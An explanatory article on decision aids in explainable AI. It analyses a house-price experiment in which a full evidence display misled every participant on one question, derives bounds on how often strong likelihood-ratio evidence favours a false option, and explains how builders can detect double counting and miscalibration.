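# Decision aids that present the strongest evidence for a wrong option

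## How a decision aid can support the wrong option

A decision aid is software that gives a person advice, evidence or both while they make a decision. Examples include a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and a valuation tool that helps a buyer estimate a house's sale price. The person still chooses among the competing answers (the options, or hypotheses), so whether the aid helps or harms depends on how the person interprets what it displays. It can do harm by displaying the most convincing evidence for a false option. People who weigh that evidence sensibly will then choose wrongly, and reading the display carefully makes the mistake more likely.

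In an experiment reported in *Towards the New XAI* (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence), Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, belonged in a low, medium or high price band. One version of their decision aid showed how strongly six features of the house counted for or against each band. On question 9, all the evidence for "medium" was positive, and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who used this version chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". The group was small, with at most 31 people, and they also had to write down their reasons. The researchers had deliberately picked some houses that their model got wrong, but they had not altered the evidence, which an ordinary statistical model produced from a public housing dataset.

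### Evidence in numbers

Suppose that a third of all houses fall in each of three price bands. Before anyone looks at a particular house, the odds that it is medium-priced are 1 to 2, which are called the prior odds. Now suppose the house scores 5 out of 10 for quality of construction, and that 60% of medium-priced houses have this score, against 15% of the others. The score is four times as common among medium-priced houses as among the others, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 4 to 2, or a 67% probability that the house is medium-priced.

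The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For an option *h* and a feature *x*, with *h̄* standing for all the other options together,

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. In the example, the weight is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), the logarithm of the prior odds is −0.69, and their sum, 0.69, corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, as before. A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero leaves the odds unchanged. If the age of the house also has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. This last step works only if age and quality provide separate information. Otherwise, an aid that adds up evidence feature by feature will overstate the support for the option.

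Calibration is agreement between stated and actual strength. If the aid in the example is well calibrated, about eight of every nine houses it gives 89% for "medium" turn out to be medium. The ninth is not medium, but the aid can show exactly the same display for it as for the other eight, with the same positive weights.

Strong evidence for a false option is misleading evidence. Even a perfectly calibrated aid will produce some of it, because some houses are unusual. A poorly calibrated aid will produce more than its own figures imply, for instance by displaying 89% where the features justify only 60%. Question 9 alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, since a single wrong answer is compatible with both. The absence of floor area from the six features may be relevant, because a large house of middling quality would look medium on such a list. This is a guess, and Le and colleagues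 do not explain why the aid was wrong in this case.

A full chart of positive evidence for a wrong option gives a sceptical user a reason to accept it. An aid that shows only the word "medium" gives the user nothing to weigh, so a sceptical user has no reason to stop being sceptical. False evidence is a different problem because somebody could catch it by looking it up, as they could if the records listed a 5-year-old house as 58 years old. Nothing in the account of question 9 suggests an error of that sort. The mistake was in the step from the features to the price, so a user who checked each feature would presumably have found it accurate and become more confident in "medium".

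Le and colleagues call the pattern on question 9 "deceptive evidence". The label is slightly unfortunate, because nobody intended to mislead the user; the pattern came from a classifier fitted to housing data. Someone could build the same display on purpose, and the user would face the same difficulty. But a reviewer who looks only for bad motives will approve an aid that fails as this one did.

### The case for showing evidence instead of an answer

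The aid that failed on question 9 was an attempt to fix a problem with recommendation-driven aids, which name one answer and usually give reasons for it. In their review of earlier experiments, Le and colleagues report that people tend to accept a recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not it is right. As a result, the person and the software together do better when the software is right and worse when it is wrong. Anchoring is part of the problem, because people who see an answer early give it too much weight and revise too little afterwards. Asking people to commit to their own answer first also has a drawback. Le and colleagues describe two studies of radiologists, which found that experts who answered first made less use of advice even when it was more accurate than they were.

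Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, based on how people actually reach decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a later test that found no significant improvement in decisions, traces his account of decision-making to two sources. One is data/frame theory, a psychological account in which people fit facts into a tentative story and then question, extend or replace the story. The other is the philosophical idea of abduction, or reasoning towards the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. In both, people reach decisions by trying out hypotheses. A recommendation interrupts this process by giving a conclusion and the reasons for that conclusion alone, so a doctor who had a different diagnosis in mind gets no help in testing it.

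Under Miller's proposal, the user picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it. The aid can also compare options, rule out unlikely ones or suggest ones the user had not thought of. It need not recommend anything, and the user decides which options to explore. Miller expected this to reduce both over-reliance (choosing the aid's answer when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). An aid that shows evidence for and against each option without naming an answer is called a hypothesis-driven aid.

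The argument is strong against anchoring but weaker against misleading evidence. Miller wants users to rely on evidence instead of recommendations, which helps to the extent that the evidence is more trustworthy than the recommendation. In many aids, including the one Le and colleagues built, a single model generates both.

### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues compared three aids. All participants saw the six feature values of each house, and what they saw besides depended on the group:

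- The recommendation-driven aid named a price band and charted the weight of evidence for and against that band.
- The explanation-only aid showed the same chart without naming the band, so that participants had to work out which one the evidence was about.
- The hypothesis-driven aid named no answer and let participants switch between charts for all three bands.

The explanation-only aid comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which tries to make people think harder by withholding something. In earlier work, Gajos and Mamykina showed people the explanation without the recommendation, hoping they would read it more carefully.

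All three aids used the same model. The researchers cut 2,616 house records to 1,920 so that each price band had 640. Because the bands were equal in size, none started with an advantage, and the option with the most total evidence could serve as the model's prediction. The researchers then chose six features. They treated quality of construction, age and location as important, and kitchen quality, fireplaces and central air conditioning as unimportant, because an owner can change a kitchen but can't change where the house is. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, trained on 80% of the records, supplied the likelihoods. It fits a bell curve to each feature within each price band and treats the features as independent.

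Each participant judged 12 houses. The researchers chose six that the model got right and six that it got wrong. Within each six, the model had high uncertainty about three houses and low uncertainty about the other three. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and grows as the probability spreads out. They counted entropy below 0.3 as low, which with natural logarithms means that the model gave more than 91% probability to a single band. So the model was confident and wrong on three of the 12 houses. The paper does not report whether question 9 was one of the three, but the pattern of evidence for that question is consistent with that.

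Experiment 1 had 302 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific. For each house, they divided 100 points among the three bands according to how likely they thought each one was, and an answer counted as correct if the right band got the most points. They did not know how often the model was wrong. Participants received a £4 fee, plus a £2 bonus if they got nine or more answers correct. Someone who always followed the model would get six of the 12 correct and miss the bonus.

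| | Recommendation-driven | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence for every band without a recommendation greatly reduced over-reliance. On the six houses that the model got wrong, participants went along with the error about 3.2 times on average, compared with 4.4 times when they had a recommendation. However, on the other six houses they rejected a correct prediction about 1.5 times instead of 1.1, and that difference was statistically significant too. The explanation-only aid reduced over-reliance by just as much, but its users rejected about 2.5 of the six correct predictions. They probably stopped using the chart because they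 could not tell what it referred to, rather than because they were more discerning. The written answers in experiment 2 also suggest this.

The Brier score combines accuracy with confidence. It is the average, over all 12 houses, of the squared difference between the likelihood a participant gave to the chosen band and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better than the other two, but participants were overconfident even with the best display. Someone who always gave the chosen band a 50% likelihood would score 0.25, whether or not the choices were right, and that is better than the average in all three groups.

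The paper's definition of over-reliance is slightly ambiguous. The text describes it as agreeing with a wrong prediction, while the formula counts any wrong answer on a house that the model got wrong. With three bands, a participant could reject a wrong "medium" and choose "low", which is also wrong, and only the formula would count this as over-reliance. On either reading, the figures imply that overall accuracy was at most about 54% with the recommendation-driven aid, 52% with the explanation-only aid and 61% with the hypothesis-driven one. Someone who always copied the model would have scored 50%.

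Participants who used the hypothesis-driven aid reported no more control over the decision, and no more trust in the aid, than those given a recommendation. This is a problem for Miller's proposal, since greater control was meant to be one of its main benefits. Le and colleagues attribute the result to each person having used only one aid, with nothing to compare it with, which is plausible but leaves the benefit unproven.

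### Why a full display failed on question 9

Experiment 2 repeated the task with 95 new participants, who had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers ran it separately because giving reasons makes people think harder and could have distorted the main results. They set aside 109 poor-quality responses and sorted the remaining 1,031 by whether the participant had used the model's evidence or had relied only on the house's features and background knowledge. People with the hypothesis-driven aid used the evidence more than the other groups did, and they cited it most often for ten of the 12 houses.

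The display is at its best in Question 6, where "low" and "medium" each had strong points for and against among the three important features. Participants noticed this. One wrote that "both medium or low could be viable" and compared how mixed the evidence was for each. Another chose "medium" because the age of the house counted heavily against "low". A participant with the recommendation-driven aid would have seen a single band and a single chart, with no sign that another band was almost as well supported. Showing every option lets people see when the evidence is close, so they can hold back or draw on their own knowledge. This probably explains much of the drop in over-reliance. Le and colleagues do not report over-reliance split by the model's uncertainty, which would test this directly.

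On question 9, the chart for "medium" was positive throughout and the chart for "high" was strongly negative, so comparing them gave no sign of a close contest. A participant who compared them would be surer of the wrong answer, "medium", than one who had looked only at the "medium" chart. The comparison also provides less confirmation than it appears to. The weight of evidence for "high" depends on how probable the features are in a high-priced house compared with all other houses, including medium ones. Features that are typical of medium houses in the model's estimates therefore raise the evidence for "medium" and lower the evidence for "high". The user sees two reasons to choose "medium", but both come from the same estimates, so if those estimates are wrong for this house, both charts are wrong.

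Le and colleagues do suggest that users scale each piece of evidence by how much the feature matters. In their example, a skin-cancer aid gives a high weight to dense hair in the image, and a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant can multiply that weight by zero. This works when the bad evidence comes from one feature and the user knows it is wrong. It could not have made the evidence for "medium" negative on question 9, because no set of positive multipliers can make a sum of positive numbers negative.

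Participants sometimes overruled the aid successfully, or at least with good reason. On question 11, one person using the recommendation-driven aid decided it had not accounted for how old the house was. But overruling the aid this way requires a visible mismatch between the features and the evidence, and question 9 seems to have had none.

The misleading evidence partly explains the unanimous answers to question 9, but the training may also have contributed. All participants first worked through three practice houses, one of which had positive evidence for "medium" on every feature. The worked answer for the hypothesis-driven group explained that this evidence meant they could be confident in "medium", which was correct. The instructions warned that the aid could be wrong about the evidence and that people might sometimes prefer their own intuition, but question 9 presented the same pattern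 that participants had just learned to trust.

### How far the result carries

The study used one dataset, three options and members of the public rather than professional valuers. Le and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect that experts would use such an aid differently. They also concede that the "true" price band of a house is somewhat subjective. Question 9 covers a single house, judged by a few dozen people, so it shows that a full and fair-looking display can mislead everyone who reads it, but not how often that happens.

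The most serious limit for anyone choosing a design is that the model was wrong half the time. This was a sensible way to get enough errors to study, but few people would deploy a model that bad, and which aid leads to fewer mistakes depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the recommendation-driven aid, the hypothesis-driven aid cut over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If those rates held for other models, and if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction went on to choose correctly, the two aids would lead to the same number of mistakes when the model was right about 76% of the time. Above that, the recommendation-driven aid would lead to fewer. The rates probably would not hold exactly, since people adjust to an aid that is usually right, and in some settings following a bad recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a good one. But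 the result does not show that hypothesis-driven aids lead to better decisions in general.

The model also made far more confident errors than a calibrated model would. It was wrong on three of the six houses for which it had low uncertainty. A calibrated model that gives its favoured option a probability above 91% should be wrong less than 9% of the time.

Later work moves from houses to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the weight of evidence to images, using visual patterns in place of house features, and demonstrates it on skin-cancer diagnosis. *From Evidence to Decision*, an extended version of the house-price study, keeps the original task, whose materials are online as *Domain 1*, and adds a skin-cancer study. According to that study's materials, *Domain 2*, participants first answer questions about their role and their experience of diagnosing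 skin cancer, then make diagnoses with both a recommendation-driven and a hypothesis-driven aid, and finally discuss the two in an interview. This addresses the complaint that participants in the house-price experiment could not compare the aids. One of the seven visual patterns shown is hair, which Le and colleagues had used as their example of strong but irrelevant evidence. The interviewers also ask whether participants used any evidence they had found themselves in the original image. Participants answering question 9 could not have looked for such evidence, because they saw only six feature values and not the house.

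## Estimating how often strong evidence will point the wrong way

If an aid uses correct probabilities, we can calculate how often it will show misleading evidence, and the rate is almost never zero. Even if the aid in the earlier example has exactly the right figures for construction quality, it will display a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "medium" for 15% of the houses that are not medium-priced. To avoid this, it would have to use a feature found only in medium-priced houses.

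The threshold at which a ratio counts as strong is a convention. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, gives benchmarks of 8 for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence, which the statistician Richard Royall proposed in 1997. The results below hold for any threshold *k* above 1.

### The universal bound

Suppose option *h* is true and *r* is a particular rival. The chance that the evidence will favour *r* over *h* by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*. To prove this, let *A* be the set of all observations *x* that are at least *k* times as probable under *r* as under *h*. Then

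$$P(A \mid h) = \sum_{x \in A} P(x \mid h) \le \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in A} P(x \mid r) = \frac{P(A \mid r)}{k} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of *A*, and the last holds because no probability exceeds 1. For continuous measurements, integrals replace the sums. The bound is 12.5% for a ratio of 8 and 3.1% for a ratio of 32, regardless of the subject or how much data the aid has. A medical test reaches the bound if it is positive for everyone with a disease and for one in eight people without it. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and exactly 12.5% of healthy people get this misleading result.

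Blume and Choi call this the universal bound in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) and credit it to Pratt and Royall. Pratt noted in *Decisions as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's Confidence Concept* (1977) that it covers only simple hypotheses, meaning options that give a definite probability to every observation. That restriction matters for aids with more than two options.

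When the evidence combines many small, independent measurements, the real rate is usually far below the bound. Royall worked out how far in 2000. Let *c* be the distance between the averages that the two options predict, in standard errors (the typical random error in such an average). If *h* is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for *r* roughly follows a normal distribution with mean −*c*²/2 and standard deviation *c*. The chance that it reaches ln *k* is therefore

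$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\ln k}{c} - \frac{c}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This is largest when *c* = √(2 ln *k*), where it equals Φ(−√(2 ln *k*)). The maximum is about 2.1% for *k* = 8 and 0.4% for *k* = 32.

The table applies the formula to a threshold of 8. Its last column assumes that the two options are equally common.

| Distance between options (standard errors) | Strong evidence for *r* when *r* is false | Strong evidence for *r* when *r* is true | Share of strong evidence for *r* that is misleading |
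|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 48% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 79% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 93% | 0.6% |

Demortier and Lyons (2014), in *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*, describe the rise and fall in the second column. Options that are very close together seldom produce strong evidence for either, and options that are far apart seldom produce it for the wrong one. The last column, however, falls from top to bottom. An aid that compares two very similar options will rarely display strong evidence for the wrong one, but any strong evidence it does display deserves the least trust.

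The normal formula is an approximation for large samples. Six features of one house are a small sample, so 1/*k* is the safer figure for an aid like the one Le and colleagues built.

### How often a strongly supported option is false

The bound limits how often strong evidence will favor an option among all the cases in which that option is false. But a user who sees strong evidence for "medium" wants to know how often houses with this display turn out not to be medium-priced. Blume and Choi distinguish these two probabilities, and confusing them can make an aid look much safer than it is.

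A perfectly calibrated aid that gives 95% to its leading option in 1,000 cases will be wrong in about 50 of them. The count will fall between roughly 36 and 64 in 19 out of 20 such batches. Since the display can look the same for the 50 wrong cases as for the other 950, a user who overrules the aid at random will give up about 19 right answers for every mistake avoided. Overruling it makes sense only for someone who has information that the aid lacks.

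Suppose the leading option is "medium" in all 1,000 cases, and that a third of all houses are medium-priced. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and since the prior odds were 1 to 2, the likelihood ratio must be 38. The universal bound for 38 is 2.6%. This is consistent with an error rate of 5% because the error rate is a share of the displays, while the bound applies to all houses that are not medium-priced. The 1,000 displays include 950 medium-priced houses, so the market must contain at least 950 of these and at least 1,900 others. The 50 misleading displays are therefore at most 2.6% of the other houses.

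The gap can be far wider when an option is rare. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of 7.5%, so more than nine in ten patients with this "fairly strong" evidence don't have the disease. A chart of weights is therefore easy to misread unless the aid also shows how common each option is.

### Selected evidence

So far the aid has displayed all its evidence. Evidence misleads much more often when it is selected, meaning that the aid displays items because they favour an option and leaves out less favourable ones.

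Imagine an aid with 20 independent items to draw on. Each has a 2.07% chance of favouring a particular false option by a factor of 8 or more, which is the normal maximum before rounding. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0207)^{20} \approx 34\%$$

If each item misled as often as the universal bound allows, the figure would be 93%.

This is especially bad because the aid has excellent evidence. If it added the weights of all 20 items, the total would favour the false option only about three times in a million. An aid that displays only the most favourable item loses almost all of that reliability, even though the item is genuine and its likelihood ratio is correct.

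A user who knows about the selection should give the item much less weight. In this example, if the option is true, each item has a 50% chance of reaching 8, so the aid is practically certain to find at least one. If the option is false, the aid finds one 34% of the time. Finding such an item therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the same arithmetic to scientists who use generative AI to try many analyses and report the best. In their illustrative figures, a false claim looks convincing in one attempt out of 50, and a researcher makes the equivalent of 20 independent attempts, which raises the chance of a convincing result from 2% to 33%. They recommend measuring this chance directly by running the whole procedure, including the selection, on cases where the target is known to be absent. For a decision aid, that would mean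 asking for the best evidence for options already known to be wrong and counting how often it looks strong.

A builder can also compensate by raising the threshold. If the aid searches *m* items and requires a ratio of *mk* to call an item strong, the chance that it calls any misleading item strong stays at or below 1/*k*. With 20 items, a threshold of 8 becomes 160, which adds 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) to the required weight of evidence.

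This estimate also depends on whether the items are independent. If all 20 items repeat one source, the chance that any of them misleads is only 2.1%, the same as for a single item. But when that source does mislead, all 20 will agree, and an aid that adds up their weights will show enormous support for a false option. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that successful results carry less evidence than their number suggests when they share a model or a flaw.

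### Several false options

Extra options also give an aid more chances to mislead. If there are *J* false options, the chance that at least one of them beats the true option by a factor of *k* is at most *J*/*k*. For three price bands, two of which are false, the bound is 25% at a ratio of 8 and 6.3% at a ratio of 32. For ten possible diagnoses, it is 28% at a ratio of 32, but at a ratio of 8 it is 9/8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Using nine times the normal maximum instead gives 19% at a ratio of 8 and 3.8% at a ratio of 32.

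These sums overstate the risk when the options are similar, because evidence for similar options tends to be misleading in the same cases. Blume and Choi give the extreme example of a trial of a drug that has no effect, where there are infinitely many false options, one for each possible size of benefit. Even if the researchers wait for the results and then pick the size that fits best, the chance that it beats "no effect" by a factor of 8 is only about 2.1% with one look at the data. The possible benefits lie along a single line, so a result that strongly supports any of them also strongly supports the best-fitting one. Price bands also lie along a line, but diagnoses may not.

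Pratt's restriction applies when an aid compares one option with all the others together, as the house-price aid did. "Not medium" includes both low- and high-priced houses, and a ratio of 8 for "medium" will appear for at most 12.5% of them. But if half of them are low-priced and half are high-priced, all the misleading displays could be for high-priced houses, and up to 25% of those houses would then be affected.

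The problem is worse for rare options. Suppose a rare disease accounts for 5% of the patients who do not have a common one. Every patient with the rare disease could receive evidence of 20 to 1 for the common disease without exceeding the bound, because 5% is 1 in 20. An aid can have a low overall rate of misleading evidence and still mislead everyone with a particular condition, so a builder should check the rate separately for each true option.

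### Collecting evidence until it looks strong

Some aids have no fixed stock of evidence. They request another test or find another document until one option looks strong enough, then stop. This sounds like a sure way to produce misleading evidence, but it does surprisingly little harm if the aid counts everything it finds. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, attributes the result to Robbins (1970), in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*. If *h* is true and the aid multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive items, then

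$$P\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid r)}{P(x_i \mid h)} \ge k \ \text{ for some } n\right) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

The bound is the same as for a single look, however long the aid continues.

A gambling comparison explains why. When *h* is true, the average likelihood ratio of the next item is

$$\sum_x P(x \mid h)\,\frac{P(x \mid r)}{P(x \mid h)} = \sum_x P(x \mid r) = 1$$

Each item of evidence is therefore a fair bet, which can raise or lower the gambler's money but doesn't change the amount they have on average. Someone who starts with £1 and quits on reaching £*k* has at most a 1 in *k* chance of getting there, because a higher chance would make their average final amount more than £1.

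Suppose each item of evidence either doubles or halves the odds on an option. If the option is false, an item doubles them a third of the time. To reach a ratio of 8, the aid needs three more doublings than halvings, and the chance that this ever happens is exactly 1 in 8. Now suppose the aid discards every item that halves the odds. It then needs only three doublings, which it will eventually get, and the chance of getting them within the first 20 items it examines is 98%. Each item it keeps is accurate, but the ratio is misleading because it omits all the evidence against the option.

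Repeated looks raise the chance of strong evidence for the false option even when the aid keeps every item. For normally distributed measurements and options one standard deviation apart, Blume and Choi's formula gives about a 7% chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the false option, compared with a maximum of 2.1% for a single look. The figure is below the 12.5% bound partly because the ratio usually jumps past 8 instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses another reason: a real run has to end, and runs that end below the threshold still account for part of the ratio's average.

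The aid must also keep the same rival throughout. If it can keep checking the data for ever, switching each time to whichever false option in a continuous range fits best, it is certain to find strong evidence for one eventually. Practical limits make this much less likely. Blume and Choi consider a trial of 500 patients in which the researchers check the results after each patient, starting once 50 have enrolled, and stop when the data support any beneficial effect 20 times as strongly as no effect. If the drug is useless, this procedure misleads them at most 5.6% of the time.

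The more familiar p-value offers no such protection. It is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a hypothesis is true, and researchers often reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Demortier and Lyons show that someone who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below a fixed threshold will eventually succeed, even if the hypothesis is true.

### E-values

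Statisticians now study these guarantees under the name e-values. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. The name dates from around 2020, though they trace the idea back most of a century. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the likelihood ratio is the simplest example, since its expected value is exactly one. The general form of Robbins's bound is Ville's inequality, which *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) credits to Ville (1939).

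The most useful addition for a builder is a safe way to combine items whose dependence is unknown. Multiplying likelihood ratios exaggerates the evidence if the items overlap, but *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that the average of the ratios is still an e-value under any form of dependence. If one item has a ratio of 8 and nineteen have a ratio of 0.5, the average is 0.875, which is no evidence for the option. Averaging is cautious and loses much of the information in independent items, but it is still far better than displaying only the 8.

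Leaving items out does not affect validity if the choice is independent of what they show, a property that *Axioms for validity* (2026) includes among those that characterise e-values. The 1/*k* bound therefore holds for the displayed features if an aid always displays the same six or picks six at random, but not if it picks the six most favourable.

E-values can also help check an aid in use. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to monitoring a model for miscalibration. Suppose an aid's stated accuracy is 95% and its owner suspects the true figure is 85%. The owner starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 after each correct answer and by 0.15/0.05 after each error, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the owner checks the score. If it is right 85% of the time,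 the alarm should come after roughly 50 cases on average.

It is less clear that a display should show an e-value as a measure of evidence. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) accepts that e-values solve the problem of sampling until a test rejects, but questions whether they measure evidence. A likelihood ratio between two fully specified options has a direct meaning for the user, who can multiply the prior odds by it. Other e-values may control the error rate without having that meaning.

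### When the real rate is higher

All these bounds assume that the aid's probabilities are correct. If its ratios are too high by a factor of 3, a displayed ratio of 8 should be about 2.7, and the bound rises from 12.5% to 37.5%. Counting the same feature twice is worse, because a ratio of 8 is then displayed as 64. The user would expect misleading evidence with a displayed ratio of 64 at most 1.6% of the time, but it could occur up to 12.5% of the time.

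More data won't necessarily make misleading evidence rarer. If the model is correct, the likelihood ratio eventually favours the true option by any factor, however large. Zhang explains that if the model is incorrect, the ratio favours whichever option fits best under that model, and does so more strongly as data accumulate, even if that option is false. The true answer may also be missing from the list of options. Demortier and Lyons point out that nobody can then calculate the error rate without more information about the missing answer.

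The other assumption is that the aid has not left out items because of what they show. A user who sees a ratio of 8 can't tell from the display whether the aid looked at one item or kept the best of 20. The user therefore also needs to know how many items the aid examined and how it chose which ones to display.

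## Finding and correcting overstated evidence in a predictive model

The 1/*k* bound holds only if the aid's likelihood ratios are correct. A builder can check them by running the aid on cases that have known answers and were not used in training, then counting how often strong evidence favours a false option. These counts reveal some faults, but they miss those caused by flaws in the training data that the test cases share.

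### Counting the same evidence more than once

Suppose an aid predicts whether a house is high-priced from ratings of its kitchen, bathrooms and floors. Each is rated "good" in 75% of high-priced houses and 25% of the others, so a good rating has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a high price. If the ratings were independent within each price group, three good ones would have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which at even prior odds gives a 96% probability of a high price. But if owners always renovate all three together and the ratings never differ, the second and third add no information. The combined ratio is then still 3, and the probability is 75%.

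In test data, this will appear as overconfidence in both high and low predictions. Only 75% of the houses given a 96% chance of being high-priced will be, and 25% of those given a 4% chance will be too. Other faults can cause the same pattern, so the builder should also check whether the features are correlated within each price band. A correlation across all houses doesn't show that two features repeat each other, because features that each indicate a high price will be correlated anyway.

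The house-price model can have this fault because it treats its six features as independent. Construction quality and kitchen quality are probably correlated even among houses in the same band. If so, each chart counts part of the evidence twice.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, proposed the method that Le and colleagues adapted, and the full version avoids double counting. It measures what each feature adds to the features before it. For an option *h* and a rival *h′*,

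$$\log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h')} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, h)}{P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, h')}$$

In the example, the kitchen contributes a weight of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), while the bathrooms and floors contribute zero. The total is right, but the split depends on the order. If the floors came first, they would contribute the full 1.10.

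These conditional probabilities can be hard to estimate, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also allow a naive Bayes shortcut. It leaves out the conditioning, which brings the double counting back. They tested how accurately a limited sample can reproduce a model's weights. They acknowledge that this test could not measure the error the shortcut causes, because both the model and the estimator assumed independence.

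The simplest fix is to merge the three ratings into one before training. Shrinking the total weight of evidence afterwards works less well. Suppose the aid also uses the house's location, which has a ratio of 3 and is independent of the ratings. When everything favours "high", the aid displays 81 instead of 9, and halving the weight of evidence corrects the error. When the location counts against "high", the aid displays 9 instead of 1, and halving the weight gives 3, which is still too high.

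### Adding up evidence feature by feature

Even a model with correct probabilities and independent features can produce a chart that favours the wrong option when there are at least three options and the chart compares each one with all the others combined. The house-price aid met both conditions, and Le and colleagues took the price band with the largest total weight as the aid's prediction.

The following example is derived from their formula and is not a published result. Three options start out equally likely, and the aid observes two features that are independent within each option.

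| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability of feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Probability of both | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| Model's final probability | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| Ratio for feature 1 against the average of the other options | 1.05 | 3.27 | 0.07 |
| Ratio for feature 2 against the average of the other options | 0.87 | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| Product of the two ratios | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.17 |

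The model ranks A first, but the chart's total is positive for B and slightly negative for A. Someone who reads the chart carefully will therefore choose B, which the model ranks second.

The error comes from averaging the rival options' probabilities separately for each feature. Feature 1 is common under B and feature 2 is common under C, so "B or C" seems to explain both features well, although neither option does so alone. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.475 × 0.575 = 0.27, but the average probability of seeing both features under B or C is 0.135. The correct ratio for A is 0.25/0.135 = 1.85, compared with 1.53 for B.

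The conditional formula gives the correct ratio. After the aid processes feature 1, B is 18 times as likely as C, so feature 2 is almost entirely a comparison between A and B. Feature 2's ratio for A rises from 0.87 to 1.76, and 1.05 × 1.76 = 1.85. If the aid processes feature 2 first, the ratios are 0.87 and 2.13, and their product is the same. Feature 2 therefore counts for A in one order and against it in the other, which would confuse anyone who saw both charts.

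For a choice between two options, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the feature weights of a naive Bayes model add up exactly. Their shortcut can give wrong results when an option is compared with a group of others rather than a single rival.

A builder can avoid the problem by comparing two named options at a time. For A against B, the ratios are 0.56 and 2 whichever feature comes first, and their product of 1.11 matches the ratio of 48% to 43%. This method can require many charts, since ten diagnoses make 45 pairs. When the options start out equally likely, the option with the largest total should always have the highest probability, so a program can easily find the fault by looking for cases where it doesn't, without being given the right answers.

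### Miscalibration

To check calibration, a builder groups the test cases by the probability the aid stated and compares that probability with how often the aid was right. If the aid gave about 90% in 200 cases and was right in 150 of them, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. This often happens because the model has learned chance patterns in a small training set. The builder should repeat the check for each option, because overstated support for "medium" can cancel out understated support for "high" in the overall figures.

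The test cases must be chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. Le and colleagues chose half of the 12 houses in their experiment because the model got them wrong, so the results cannot show how well the model was calibrated.

Even when an aid's ratios are right, its probabilities can be wrong if the mix of cases differs from the one it was trained on. The house-price model was trained on equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses. With that mix, a ratio of 9 in favour of "high" gives a probability of 82%, but if only one house in ten is high-priced, the same ratio gives 50%. The aid should do this calculation for the user. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners, seven struggled with the probabilities that apply before any evidence, and most eventually ignored them or used them incorrectly.

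Charts can also exaggerate the evidence when they explain a model whose inner workings are hidden. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the weights for such a model using its predictions instead of the true answers. The results help show what drives the model, but they are not evidence about the case.

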